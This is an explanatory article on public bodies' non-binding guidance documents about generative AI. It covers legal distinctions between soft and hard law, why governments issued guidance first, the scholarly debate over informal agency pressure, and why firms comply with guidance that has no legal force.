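# Soft guidance documents as a first regulatory response to generative AI

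## What is a soft guidance document?

A soft guidance document is a text in which a public body says how it thinks people should act, or how it interprets the law, without creating a new legal duty. Ministries, regulators and agencies publish such texts on subjects as varied as school uniforms and drug trials. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they began to publish guidance on generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Teachers, doctors and civil servants were among the first readers. If a teacher in 2023 wondered whether she could paste a pupil's essay into a chatbot, any official answer she found was usually not legally binding.

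People disagree about whether such documents achieve much, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some legal vocabulary.

### Soft law, hard law and guidance

*Hard law* means statutes, regulations and other rules that courts or regulators can enforce. *Soft law* is any instrument that sets substantive expectations which government cannot directly enforce. This definition follows Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant's *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings, which describes a database of 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019. Soft law includes private technical standards, codes of best practice and companies' statements of principle. Public bodies acting alone created only 36% of the programmes, and guidance documents belong to this group. About 30% of the 634 programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

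*Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law* (Eliantonio, Korkea-aho and Mörth, 2023) notes that generations of scholars have failed to define soft law clearly. It cites a suggestion by Fabien Terpan, a contributor to the handbook, to place soft law between hard law and non-law and classify it by function. Pre-law prepares for a future statute, post-law adds detail to an existing one, and para-law substitutes for a missing one. A ministry's explanation of how existing privacy law applies to chatbots is post-law. If the ministry also recommends a minimum age for using them, in a country where no statute sets one, that recommendation is para-law.

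### What makes a rule binding

A rule is binding when the right body has made it by the right procedure and somebody can enforce it. Legislatures pass statutes, which can give a minister or an agency the power to fill in detail through regulations (called delegated or secondary legislation in Britain). These regulations are as binding as the statute if they stay within that power. How much a statute should leave to regulations remains disputed. The House of Lords' Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee argued in its 2021 report *Democracy Denied?* that bills should contain the principal points of policy and leave only the detail of implementation to regulations.

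The most practical test of whether a document is binding is how it can be enforced. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, said in a 2017 recommendation that a standard binds the public if breaking it can, on its own, be a ground for action against someone. Suppose a ministry advises schools not to enter pupils' names into a chatbot, and one school enters them anyway. A regulator who wants to penalise that school may well cite the advice, but has to show that the school broke something else, such as a privacy statute.

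### One rule at six strengths

The invented rule about pupils' names can take at least six legal forms, which differ less in their wording than in who backs the rule.

| Form | How the rule might read | What follows if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | "We recommend that schools do not enter pupils' names into a chatbot." | Nothing, unless the school has also broken another law. |
| Statutory guidance | "Schools should not enter pupils' names into a chatbot." Under an Act, schools must have regard to this text. | A court can ask whether the school considered the guidance and had a good reason to depart from it. |
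| Internal directive | "To all department staff, including teachers in department schools: do not enter pupils' names into a chatbot." | The employer can discipline the employee. Parents and companies gain no rights. |
| Guidance mandate | "Every school district must adopt a policy on chatbots and pupils' data by 1 July." | A district without a policy breaks the law. A district whose policy allows names does not. |
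| Regulation | "A school must not enter a pupil's name into a chatbot." A minister makes this under powers in an Act. | A regulator or court can enforce it. A court can also strike it down if the minister exceeded the powers. |
| Statute | The same sentence, in an Act that the legislature has passed. | A regulator or court can enforce it, and only the legislature can amend or repeal it. |

The table's order is rough. The internal directive may be the most forceful item for a teacher on the department's payroll, because her employer can act on it immediately, but it has no direct force for anyone else. The guidance mandate has the full authority of a statute but almost no content. Newspapers may report such a law as a state "regulating AI in schools", even though the state has only required someone to write guidance.

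Statutory guidance is the form that most often confuses people, because decision-makers have a legal duty to consider it but not to obey it. The English rules on excluding pupils are an example. In *TZA, R (on the application of) v A Secondary School* (2025), the Court of Appeal listed their layers: a section of a 2002 Act, 2012 regulations under that section, and guidance from the Secretary of State for Education, to which regulation 27 requires decision-makers to have regard. According to an older edition of the exclusion guidance, which the High Court quoted in *S & Anor, R (on the application of) v Independent Appeal Panel* (2006), the guidance did not have the force of statute, but the government expected panels to follow it unless they had good reason not to.

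Judges do accept such reasons. In a 2015 case about admissions to the London Oratory School, covered in Schools Week's *OSA came to flawed conclusion*, the judge allowed the school to depart from diocesan guidance it had a duty to consider, provided it had a clear and proper reason. How strong the reason must be depends partly on the Act. *Introduction and principles*, a Legal Action Group text on English public law, distinguishes between a duty to "act under" guidance, a duty simply to have regard to it, and a *direction*, which a public authority must obey if it is lawful. The official label is a less reliable indicator of how binding guidance is. In *Schools: statutory guidance*, the Department for Education asks schools to follow the contents unless they have a very good reason not to, but adds that they must follow some of the guidance without exception.

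### Why American agencies can skip the usual procedure

A US agency that wants to make a binding regulation must normally follow section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946. It publishes a notice of the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and invites written comments from anyone interested. It must consider and answer the significant comments, then issue the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, ordinarily at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Rules made through this process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, have the "force and effect of law", as the US Supreme Court put it in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015).

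The same section exempts "interpretative rules", in which an agency tells the public how it reads a statute or regulation, and "general statements of policy", in which it says how it plans to use its discretion. Many scholars and agencies now call both of these guidance, as the Administrative Conference of the United States noted in 2019. In theory, they are exempt because the public needs a say before an agency imposes new duties, and guidance imposes none. Senator James Lankford gave a practical reason at a 2016 US Senate hearing, *Examining the Use of Agency Regulatory Guidance, Part II*, where he said Congress had seen that agencies need to get timely information to the people their decisions affect. The Administrative Conference adds that policy statements usually take less time and money than regulations and are generally better suited to dealing with uncertainty.

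In *Perez* the Supreme Court observed that this convenience has a drawback, because an interpretive rule does not carry the weight of law when a case reaches a judge. That drawback has since grown. *DOJ's Shifting View of Guidance Documents* (Burba and Mathur, 2025) points to the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which limited the deference that judges give to agencies' readings of statutes.

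An agency can reverse guidance as easily as it can issue it, as *Perez* illustrates. In 1999 and 2001 the Department of Labor wrote that mortgage-loan officers did not fall within an exemption from overtime pay. In 2006, after new regulations, it wrote that they did, and in 2010 it changed its position again, all without inviting comment. The mortgage bankers sued over the last change and lost, because an agency that may issue an interpretation without inviting comment may also replace it that way. In 2025 the US Department of Education rescinded a 2015 letter on schools' obligations to pupils who are learning English, saying it was "not aligned with administration priorities". Schools had relied on the letter for years, Education Week (2025) reported.

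The exemption gives agencies a reason to put new duties into documents they call guidance. Levin, in *Rulemaking and the guidance exemption*, thinks it may be the most frequently litigated issue of federal rulemaking procedure. A disclaimer does not make a document non-binding if the agency then treats it as binding, as a recent dispute, also from education, shows. In February 2025 the Department of Education sent schools and universities a four-page "Dear Colleague" letter on race and diversity programmes. The letter carried a disclaimer that it lacked the force of law, but the department announced that it would begin assessing compliance within 14 days, and institutions stood to lose federal money. That August, a federal court in Maryland found that the department had extended civil rights law to new kinds of conduct, including what teachers say in class, and had therefore made a binding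 rule without notice and comment. The government dropped its appeal in January 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### The nearest British and European equivalents

Britain has no general counterpart to notice and comment. Parliament is the check on regulations and can debate and reject many of them, but most guidance never goes before it. The House of Lords has long complained about this. *House of Lords Constitution Committee Reports on Delegated Powers* (Elliott and Tierney, 2018) quotes the committee's response to a government that wanted to fill gaps in a bill later: "Guidance is not legislation and should not be treated as such." In a 2022 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Legislation* (2022), Lord Blencathra complained of "disguised legislation", meaning the growing stock of guidance that people must have regard to but Parliament has never approved. Some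 Acts add a safeguard. For example, a recent clause headed *Duty to have regard to guidance*, not yet in force when published, requires the minister to consult the authorities concerned before giving them guidance.

The EU treaties make regulations, directives and decisions binding, but not recommendations and opinions. The European Commission also issues many guidelines and communications. Eliantonio and colleagues call its procedures for making soft law "famously obscure", although one of their contributors, Oana Ştefan, found that the Commission consults outsiders more than its reputation suggests.

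### How one text can bind an official and only advise a company

Suppose an education ministry publishes a page of rules on chatbots, including the rule about pupils' names. If the ministry instructs its staff to follow the page, they must do so as employees, and they can lose their jobs if they do not. A firm that sells software to schools does not work for the ministry, so it can ignore the page unless a statute, regulation or contract requires it to comply.

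In the United States, a 2007 bulletin from the White House budget office, quoted by the Administrative Conference, allows agencies to bind their own employees "as a matter of their supervisory powers" without first seeking public comment. The Administrative Procedure Act separately exempts matters of agency management and personnel from its rulemaking procedure. The Conference says these instructions must not stop members of the public from arguing for another lawful approach. For example, an agency might require front-line officials to follow the guidance but let their superiors authorise exceptions.

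*Generative AI in public administration in light of the regulatory awakening* (Weerts, 2025) draws the same distinction more generally. Plans, strategies and guidelines can affect civil servants and agencies inside an administration without binding anyone outside it, and in principle they are not subject to court review.

The US Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025) is a one-page example. In it, the Attorney General orders a subordinate to report to her within 30 days. The subordinate must obey, but under a footnote, the memo gives no one else an enforceable right. The Attorney General also condemns agencies that use guidance as a substitute for rulemaking.

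The software firm may still follow the guidance. Companies often comply with texts that do not bind them, particularly when they need something from the official whom the text does bind.

### What would count as success or failure

A guidance document on generative AI can lead to law, turn into industry practice, or come to nothing.

A soft guidance document *hardens* when a statute, regulation or court ruling takes over its content. Evidence of this would be the same definition, the same list of data to keep out of a chatbot, or a reference to the document in the bill or its explanatory notes. A later law on the same subject is weaker evidence, because legislators may have taken the idea from a lawsuit, a scandal or a neighboring state. It would be odd to credit permissive guidance with a law that overturns it by imposing a ban.

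Claims about industry practice need evidence of what organizations do. A hospital contract that requires vendors to follow the guidance, or a changed default setting in a product, is stronger evidence than a press release. The timing of a change can suggest that the guidance influenced it, but companies also change products because of pressure from customers, insurers or foreign laws. The best evidence would compare firms or schools covered by the document with similar ones that are not, but such comparisons are rare.

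Showing that guidance had no effect is harder, since an effect may exist where nobody has looked. Evidence could come from surveys in which the intended readers have never heard of the document, or from audits that find no difference in what people do. Withdrawal alone does not show that a document had no effect, since American schools used the letter on English learners for years before the department dropped it. Researchers do sometimes conclude that soft law has failed. In the handbook that Eliantonio and colleagues edited, Birte Böök and Linda Senden examine soft law on gender equality and conclude that it has not been enough to achieve the intended legal implementation or changes in behaviour.

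## Why did most governments answer generative AI with guidance first?

In education, guidance was the usual first response. Vidal, Vincent-Lancrin and Yun compared 18 countries and jurisdictions for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, in early 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT appeared. None had passed a regulation specifically on generative AI in education. Nine had published non-binding guidance, and seven were drafting new or updated texts. France and Korea had proposed regulations that were awaiting approval. Schools set their own rules within data protection law in nine of the 18, some of which also had national guidance.

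### How much AI governance is soft law?

Soft law on AI was plentiful well before ChatGPT. Gutierrez and Marchant at Arizona State University compiled an inventory of 634 programmes through a scoping review, a broad search that maps what exists on a subject. As they explain in the OECD's *Soft law 2.0*, each programme fitted their definition of soft law, dealt with the governance or management of AI, and had appeared by the end of 2019. More than half (344) were recommendations or strategies, 158 were statements of principle, and only 12 were voluntary moratoria or bans. According to Brookings, the search found just 20 programmes from 2001 to 2014, while about 90% dated from 2017 to 2019. Governments acting alone had created 51% of the European programmes but only 24% of the American ones.

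*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) uses Gutierrez and Marchant's inventory to illustrate the claim that soft law on AI has developed faster than hard law and that there is more of it. That may well be true, but the inventory cannot show it because Gutierrez and Marchant did not count hard law. Their search also ended three years before ChatGPT was released.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Brazil, Japan and Kenya. It counted provisions on general-purpose AI, the class of models that can perform many different tasks and that power products like ChatGPT. The count covered four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.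 As of 30 July 2026, it had found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 provisions, or 22%, were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of them. Half of the jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own.

The other 78% includes national strategies and bills that have not passed, as well as guidance. The researchers chose the sample for its range, and it leaves out the United States and China, so the percentage does not describe the world as a whole. They also left out classroom guidance because it fell below their threshold for serious harm. Counting it would presumably have lowered the binding share.

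By contrast, when the MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to classify the documents in AGORA, a mostly American dataset of AI laws and policies, the overwhelming majority came out as hard law. However, only 43% of those hard-law documents had been enacted, and 46% were defunct. American legislators evidently wrote many AI bills that never became law. Whether soft law dominates AI governance therefore depends on what one counts. It is easier to show that guidance came first, at least in education.

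### Two governments that acted with legal force

China and Italy went beyond guidance. In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, Chinese regulators issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which bind companies that offer such services to the public and took effect that August. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) places China at the command-and-control end of a regulatory continuum, the United States at the laissez-faire end, and the EU in between.

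Italy did not need a new rule. Its data protection authority already had powers under EU privacy law, and at the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there for about four weeks and restored it after making changes. (Some American school districts had banned the chatbot even sooner, within weeks of its release.)

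Any explanation of why most other governments chose guidance has to account for these two as well.

### The pacing problem

The most common explanation is the *pacing problem*, in which a technology changes faster than governments can make law. A legislature may need years to pass a statute, and by then the product it was meant to cover may have changed greatly. A ministry can publish guidance online in weeks and replace it the following term. The researcher Anna Jobin told Tech Monitor (2021) that soft law comes first for new technologies because it "can be accomplished much faster".

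Uncertainty about harms makes the problem worse. In 2023 nobody knew whether chatbots would mainly help pupils cheat, leak their data or teach them falsehoods. The Stanford researchers write that legislators may inhibit the technology if they act against every hypothetical risk, but may lose the chance to steer it if they hold back. Most of the experts who could help them decide work for the companies they would be regulating.

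If this explanation is right, we would expect governments to revise their guidance often and to pass binding law once the facts are clearer. There is good evidence of early revision. Nine governments in the survey by Vidal and colleagues had guidance, and by December 2023 four of them (Czechia, England, Luxembourg and New Zealand) were updating it or preparing more. Japan's education ministry called its July 2023 document "Temporary Guidelines".

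Guidance may not lead to law. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalls discussions about nanotechnology some 15 years earlier, in which some participants insisted that only hard law would do. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote. Marchant takes this as a reason not to wait for legislators. But 15 years is a long time even for a legislature, so something besides slowness must have prevented such a law.

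The pace of the technology also doesn't explain China's response. Generative AI was moving as fast in China as in Britain, yet Chinese regulators made a binding rule within months and dealt with the uncertainty by calling it interim. The pacing problem therefore depends as much on how a country makes law as on the technology.

Uncertainty also seems to matter less when the harm is familiar, because a legislator can ban faked videos of candidates without predicting how language models will develop. Schwab and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 binding instruments in their sample imposed duties without defining general-purpose AI. Many of these rules extend older ones, such as those on election campaigns or online safety, to AI-generated material.

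### Laws that already applied

Governments could answer some questions about generative AI by explaining how existing law applied. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that, according to recent studies, about 88% of the regulatory gaps that AI created in the United States needed only a clarification or amendment, and about 12% needed a new law. These figures predate ChatGPT, and clarification can be a large undertaking, but guidance is well suited to it.

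According to Vidal and colleagues, the Department for Education's 2023 policy paper on generative AI in education advised schools in England on protecting personal data and pupils' intellectual property. It referred them to existing statutory guidance on keeping children safe for online safety, and to the exam boards' rules for cheating. In the previous section's terms, this is mostly post-law guidance. A school that ignored the paper could still have broken the law, but that law would have predated ChatGPT.

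### The cost of making a binding rule

American agencies have an obvious reason to prefer guidance, since it lets them skip notice and comment. They may also want to escape scrutiny. Brito notes in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* that agencies often use informal documents to avoid White House review and other checks thought to slow rulemaking.

Guidance is no less popular in countries where ministers can make regulations more easily, which suggests that American procedure is not the main cause. Britain has no general equivalent of notice and comment, yet 12 of the 16 British documents that Schwab and colleagues examined were soft law or otherwise non-binding. They found five documents in Japan, none of which were hard law.

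Statutes are hard to pass almost everywhere because they need a majority. Brazil's general AI bill had been before the legislature for more than three years when Schwab and colleagues finished their survey. Two Chilean experts told the survey team that they did not expect Chile's 2024 bill to go further in its existing form, because academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the government's text at hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it.

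Brazil also provides something close to a controlled comparison. While the general bill was stuck, the National Council of Justice, which governs the country's courts, issued a binding resolution in 2025 on how courts may use AI. Its requirements include reporting certain incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. The council needed no vote in Congress, which supports the idea that the difficulty of adopting binding rules matters. But the council also had authority over the courts, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two factors.

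### Who had the power to bind whom

A public body can bind outsiders only if a law gives it the power. Without such a law, it can only advise or ask the legislature to act. If this is why most governments began with guidance, advice should come mostly from bodies without that power, and binding rules should appear where a regulator or statute already covered the subject.

Italy fits this prediction well, and so do most of the findings of Schwab and colleagues. They identified 144 bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI. Governments had created 31 of them specifically for AI, and only four of those had enforcement powers, one of them a Kenyan office that so far exists only in a bill. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models that companies choose to submit, but it has no statutory mandate and cannot order a company to change a model. All 12 of Britain's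 binding provisions are in two statutes on other subjects, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

The researchers also coded 181 provisions as recommendations. Of these, 126 came from bodies without enforcement powers, as the explanation predicts. The remaining 55 came from bodies that had them. Financial regulators are the clearest example: all five of the financial-sector documents in the sample were soft law, although most of their issuers supervise the firms they were writing to. Such a regulator may see little need for a formal rule if its firms already take its advice seriously. (Power to enforce existing rules is also different from power to make new ones, and the coding does not separate them.)

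Under a federal constitution, a national government that does not run schools or hospitals can advise them but must leave binding rules to states or provinces. Divided powers cannot explain why California and Oregon, which have authority over their schools, also began with guidance.

Other states offered practical help. The State Educational Technology Directors Association (SETDA) surveyed leaders in 46 states for a 2024 report. SETDA's *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity Top List of State Education Technology Priorities* (2024) highlights officials in Indiana, Kentucky, Maine, Virginia and Washington, whose work included developing tools for using AI safely and responsibly in classrooms. By 2025 AI had become the states' top priority in educational technology, but Whiteboard Advisors' *Shocker* (2025) still described their response as policy guidance, training and new staff posts.

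Finland, Iceland and Sweden also left the rules on generative AI to schools, although they are unitary states rather than federations. Like federations, they are used to local control over education, which a ministry may be reluctant to disturb because of a single technology.

### Encouraging use

Many governments wanted people to use generative AI. A strict rule would have discouraged its use, but saying nothing might have done so too, because a cautious teacher may avoid a tool if she is unsure whether it is allowed. Guidance can give her permission without committing the government to much.

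The early education documents were fairly permissive. Vidal and colleagues report that schools in all 18 jurisdictions could use generative AI, in ten of them under official guidance and in the rest by practice. In their guidance, seven governments explicitly encouraged teachers to use it, and five encouraged students as well. England's policy paper drew on an earlier government white paper that argued for a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation". In Canada, an expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government preferred to regulate sector by sector because it prioritised commercialisation.

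The wish to encourage AI explains the tone of many guidance documents better than it explains their legal form. Governments can promote a technology by statute as well. Korea encouraged teachers and students to use generative AI, and its proposed regulation was part of an "Artificial Intelligence Education Promotion Act". It later passed a binding AI law covering the whole economy. Guidance can also restrict use. Seven of the 18 governments recommended a minimum age, and four recommended that schools use only approved tools.

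### Avoiding blame

Guidance may also have appealed to ministers because it protected them politically. Parents and journalists were demanding a response in early 2023. Ministers risked looking foolish if they banned chatbots that proved useful, and risked blame for the first scandal if they required schools to use them. Publishing advice let them respond while leaving the decision to head teachers.

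If this motive were common, we would expect the documents to leave hard choices to their readers and assign nobody to check the results, and many do. Schwab and colleagues found that more than half of the recommendations in their sample had no basis other than the issuing body's authority to publish them. Of 127 prohibitions, most of them outside binding law, 56% did not specify how anyone would detect a breach.

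Blame avoidance is a plausible motive, but the case for it is circumstantial, because a ministry with no legal power, or one that sincerely respects schools' autonomy, would write much the same text. Only evidence of what officials were thinking, such as internal emails or interviews, could tell these explanations apart. The experts whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed on Canada, Chile and Japan talked about commercial priorities, political opposition and habits of compliance.

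Legal power and the difficulty of passing statutes fit the cases best of these explanations. They account for Italy and China as well as the stalled bills in Brazil and Chile. The pacing problem explains why officials felt they had to publish something quickly, but not why some countries still had no binding rules in 2026.

### Wu's case for informal threats

Whether guidance was a good choice is a separate question that American lawyers were debating long before ChatGPT. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, started the modern debate. Most scholars regarded informal pressure by agencies as an abuse, or at best a symptom of a broken rulemaking process, but Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011) defended it for industries undergoing rapid change, "under conditions of 'high uncertainty'".

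Wu argues that an agency facing a new technology has three options. It can make law, but that may fix a rule for many years based on poorly understood facts, and invite years of litigation. It can do nothing, but then companies will settle the industry's norms and business models without public input. Or it can warn companies about conduct it dislikes, and withdraw the warning if it turns out to be mistaken. Wu thinks such warnings are much harder to justify in a mature industry, where the facts are clearer.

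His main success story comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications. In a 2004 speech, its chairman, Michael Powell, told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' freedom to reach the applications of their choice, although no rule required them to. The following year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet phone calls. The company admitted no wrongdoing but paid $15,000 and signed a consent decree, a settlement in which it promised to change its conduct.

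Generative AI in 2023 clearly met Wu's condition of high uncertainty, but most guidance on it was not a threat in his sense. He counted warning letters, official speeches and private meetings as threats only if they gave some warning of agency action, and he expressly excluded "mere policy guidelines". A ministry's advice that teachers check a chatbot's answers, for example, gives no such warning. The 2025 "Dear Colleague" letter on diversity programmes, with federal money at stake, is much closer to what he meant.

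Wu's reasoning still partly applies. If uncertainty can justify threats, it should justify advice more easily, because people risk less by ignoring advice. But for the same reason, advice is less likely to change how companies behave while an industry is forming, which was the benefit he cared about most.

### Brito's rule-of-law objection

Jerry Brito, then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, thought Wu's thesis was wrong and "dangerous". In his view, Wu offers a false choice between regulating and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can gather them through a public inquiry, a staff investigation or a workshop. If it has no time for that, the Administrative Procedure Act provides for expedited and emergency rules.

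Brito also sees a contradiction in Wu's claim that companies are free to ignore a threat. Agencies make threats because they expect them to work. If threats change behaviour, mistaken threats do damage, and an agency is most likely to be mistaken in a fast-moving industry it does not understand. A company may also find it hard to challenge a threat in court. Courts have tended to treat Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warning letters, for example, as too preliminary to review.

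Besides these practical points, Brito invokes a principle from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Under the rule of law, government follows rules it has announced in advance, so that people can plan. An official who can secure compliance by giving a speech is not bound by such rules. Brito compares the method to a protection racket. Wu himself had already joked that Don Corleone, the mafia boss in *The Godfather*, used threats rather than notice and comment.

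Brito's main example is the maker of Buckyballs, small magnetic balls sold as a desk toy. In 2010 the Consumer Product Safety Commission contacted the company because its "13+" label did not meet a new standard covering children under 14. The company changed the label, added warnings and cooperated in a voluntary recall. Brito argues that the commission's threats eventually drove the company out of business. The agency had a real concern, since children had swallowed the magnets and suffered intestinal blockages, but the case shows how much an informal process can harm its target.

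These objections apply fully when a regulator can punish the recipient, but only weakly to a ministry's advice on chatbots. Brito's alternatives also suit a different problem from the one many education officials had. An inquiry might have helped them decide how to regulate OpenAI, but teachers in 2023 needed to know quickly whether existing privacy law let them upload an essay to a chatbot.

### Cortez on what happens later

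In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) worries less about an agency's first threat to regulate than about the years after it. A tentative policy can "calcify" as companies adapt to it and officials move on to other things, so a weak temporary position becomes permanent. It may then take an external shock to reopen the subject, usually a tragedy or some other massive failure.

Cortez's example is the FDA's treatment of computerised medical devices. About 25 years before he wrote, the agency took the kind of flexible, informal approach that Wu would later recommend. It kept that approach through a revolution in computing, and its policy became stale and counterproductive. He contrasts this with the FCC, which also began with threats about the internet but soon turned them into binding regulations and enforced them. He concludes that agencies should either use threats only as a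 short-term step towards binding law, or regulate early and limit the risk of error with timing rules, such as an expiry date.

The FCC is a more complicated example than this contrast suggests. Brito's account of the same events shows that the commission put Powell's principles into a policy statement in 2005 and enforced it against Comcast, a large internet provider, in 2008. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out that action because the commission had no jurisdiction over Comcast's internet service. The commission adopted binding rules through notice and comment only after that ruling, six years after Powell's speech. The same court struck down the core of those rules in 2014. The commission adopted new ones in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and another appeals court set them aside in January 2025.

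An agency can follow Cortez's advice only if it has the legal power, and binding rules can be unstable too. Two agencies are also a small sample. But his warning about calcification applies to harmless advice as much as to threats, which makes it more relevant to generative AI than Brito's. It can also be tested. If Cortez is right, many of the documents from 2023 should still be in place years later, with few revisions and no law behind them. The ten jurisdictions without binding provisions in mid-2026 are consistent with this, although three and a half years is short compared with the FDA's 25.

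### A stopgap or the new normal?

Wu and Cortez both treat informal policy as a phase, but Hagemann, Skees and Thierer argue in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* that soft law has already become the dominant way of governing new technology, at least in the United States. They point to driverless cars, drones, connected devices and medical technology. Software keeps entering new sectors and changing within them, so on their view the settled period in which Wu would return to ordinary rulemaking may never arrive. They expect hard law to keep giving way "for better or worse", and they suggest improvements to soft law because they think we will have to live with it.

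Gutierrez and Marchant made a similar forecast in 2021, predicting that soft law would be the dominant form of AI governance "for the foreseeable future" (quoted in *Regulatory Markets*, 2023). Marchant had earlier been more cautious, writing in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that soft law was inherently imperfect but would have to fill the gap "at least in the short term".

The figures from Schwab and colleagues support the forecast by Hagemann and colleagues that soft law would dominate, at least in the countries Schwab's team studied, but they do not show that it is replacing hard law. Since the forecast, the EU and Korea have passed economy-wide AI statutes. Brazil has no such statute, but it has 18 binding provisions on courts, elections and crime. Even in Britain, where most of the documents are soft law, Parliament added binding rules on AI in a 2026 act about crime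 and policing.

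## Why would anyone follow guidance that has no legal force?

A company that ignores guidance breaks no law, yet American companies often treat guidance as an order. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people who write guidance or deal with it. He concluded that the pressure to comply is often real, but that it comes mostly from how Congress has designed the regulatory schemes and only occasionally from officials' intent. Critics of federal agencies tend to think that officials do intend it. The law professor Robert Anthony made the best-known case for that view in 1992, arguing that agencies often set out to bind the public through documents they called non-binding.

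### What the interviews can show

Parrillo held the interviews in 2016 and 2017 for a study commissioned by the Administrative Conference of the United States. About half of his interviewees worked in industry and a quarter in agencies, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions. Nearly half were experts on either the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the FDA, and the others knew about workplace safety, energy, farming, aviation, health programmes or banking.

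Interviews can reveal unwritten expectations but not how common a practice is, as Edward Rubin points out in his 2022 Jotwell review. Parrillo also found his interviewees by asking well-connected people for names, so he presumably met few who had never read a guidance document.

Parrillo's best evidence against the theory of intent comes from cases where the same guidance has different effects. Under the Clean Water Act, a landowner who is unsure whether a marshy field counts as protected water can ask the Army Corps of Engineers before building, or build without asking and risk a lawsuit from the EPA. The same guidance document covers both choices. A lawyer at an environmental group told Parrillo that for owners who ask first, a binding regulation might work much like the guidance. For owners who do not ask, the lack of a regulation "has a real effect", because the EPA has to build each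 case from scratch. This is one lawyer's account, but the document's wording cannot explain the difference.

### Needing the agency's consent

The first of Parrillo's four sources of pressure is *pre-approval*, a requirement to get an agency's consent before selling a product or receiving a benefit. Drug companies, for example, need the FDA's approval to sell a new drug. A former senior FDA official told Parrillo that the two rules for getting it are to "find out what FDA wants" and then "do it and don't argue". A company may spend $100 million on studies, and it can learn from guidance beforehand which designs the agency is likely to accept. According to a trade association official, companies seeking approval follow even draft guidance almost without exception.

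The pressure to follow an agency's guidance grows with the value of the approval a company needs from it, the uncertainty of getting that approval, the burden of reapplying after a refusal, and the agency's freedom to delay. Carmakers do what the EPA's emissions office asks because a wait of a year or two could let a competitor get ahead. A paper mill renewing its five-year permit can argue with the same agency because its old permit stays valid until the new one arrives.

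The pressure to follow guidance can also disappear once the agency grants approval. Pesticide makers follow EPA guidance on safety studies until they have registered a product. After that, an EPA official said, a company can answer further requests with "thanks, we're not interested".

### Continuous monitoring

Banks follow guidance largely because they deal with their regulators repeatedly. A team of examiners typically visits for several weeks, and the biggest banks have examiners on site all year. The rules are too complicated for any bank to obey all of them all the time, so every bank wants examiners who will treat its mistakes as honest. Following guidance is a way to earn that goodwill. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something "was only guidance".

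A firm may give up a regulator's goodwill if enough money is at stake. A policy researcher who used to work in consumer finance thought that a business line worth $10 million or $20 million would not justify antagonising a regulator, but that one worth $100 million might.

Companies' fears can have this effect even if they are inaccurate. Several people who dealt with the FDA told Parrillo that companies exaggerate the risk of retaliation. One said that the staff who review new products would not know about a company's dispute with the agency's enforcement side.

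### Staff whose job is to comply

The employees who decide whether a company follows guidance often have their own reasons to follow it. In 1991 new federal sentencing guidelines encouraged firms to set up compliance programmes, and prosecutors later made such programmes a condition of many settlements. Some large firms have since hired hundreds of compliance officers. Drug and device makers also have regulatory affairs departments, usually staffed by scientists and engineers, whose main asset is their relationship with the FDA.

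Many of these employees are not lawyers and care little about the difference between guidance and regulations. When a healthcare lawyer lectured to a group of compliance officers, they were taken aback by the idea of questioning whether an agency had followed the right procedure. Rubin adds that these departments also have a self-interested motive, because urging the firm to follow guidance makes them more important.

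Small firms can hire the same expertise. Many doctors' practices pay billing companies to keep up with guidance from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. In workplace safety, by contrast, companies with fewer than 500 to 1,000 employees rarely have a full-time specialist.

### Enforcement after the fact

An agency may also take action against a firm after the event, and its guidance indicates how it will read the law when it does. Parrillo lists four factors that determine how much a firm has to fear, and they fit into a simple formula:

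**expected cost of ignoring guidance = d × (E + q × S)**

Here *d* is the chance that the agency detects the conduct and starts proceedings, *E* is what the proceedings cost the firm whatever the outcome, *q* is the chance that the firm loses, and *S* is the sanction if it does. *E* includes legal fees, managers' time and bad publicity. A firm that cares only about its average costs will follow the guidance if doing so costs less than the result of this formula.

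The table applies the formula to two imaginary businesses, using invented numbers. Following the guidance would cost each business $8,000 a year.

| | Small factory, rarely inspected | Clinic that bills a public insurer |
|---|---|---|
| *d*, per year | 1% | 10% |
| *E* | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| *q* | 50% | 30% |
| *S* | $4,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected cost of ignoring the guidance | 0.01 × ($5,000 + $2,000) = $70 | 0.10 × ($100,000 + $600,000) = $70,000 |
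| Cheaper choice | Ignore it | Follow it |

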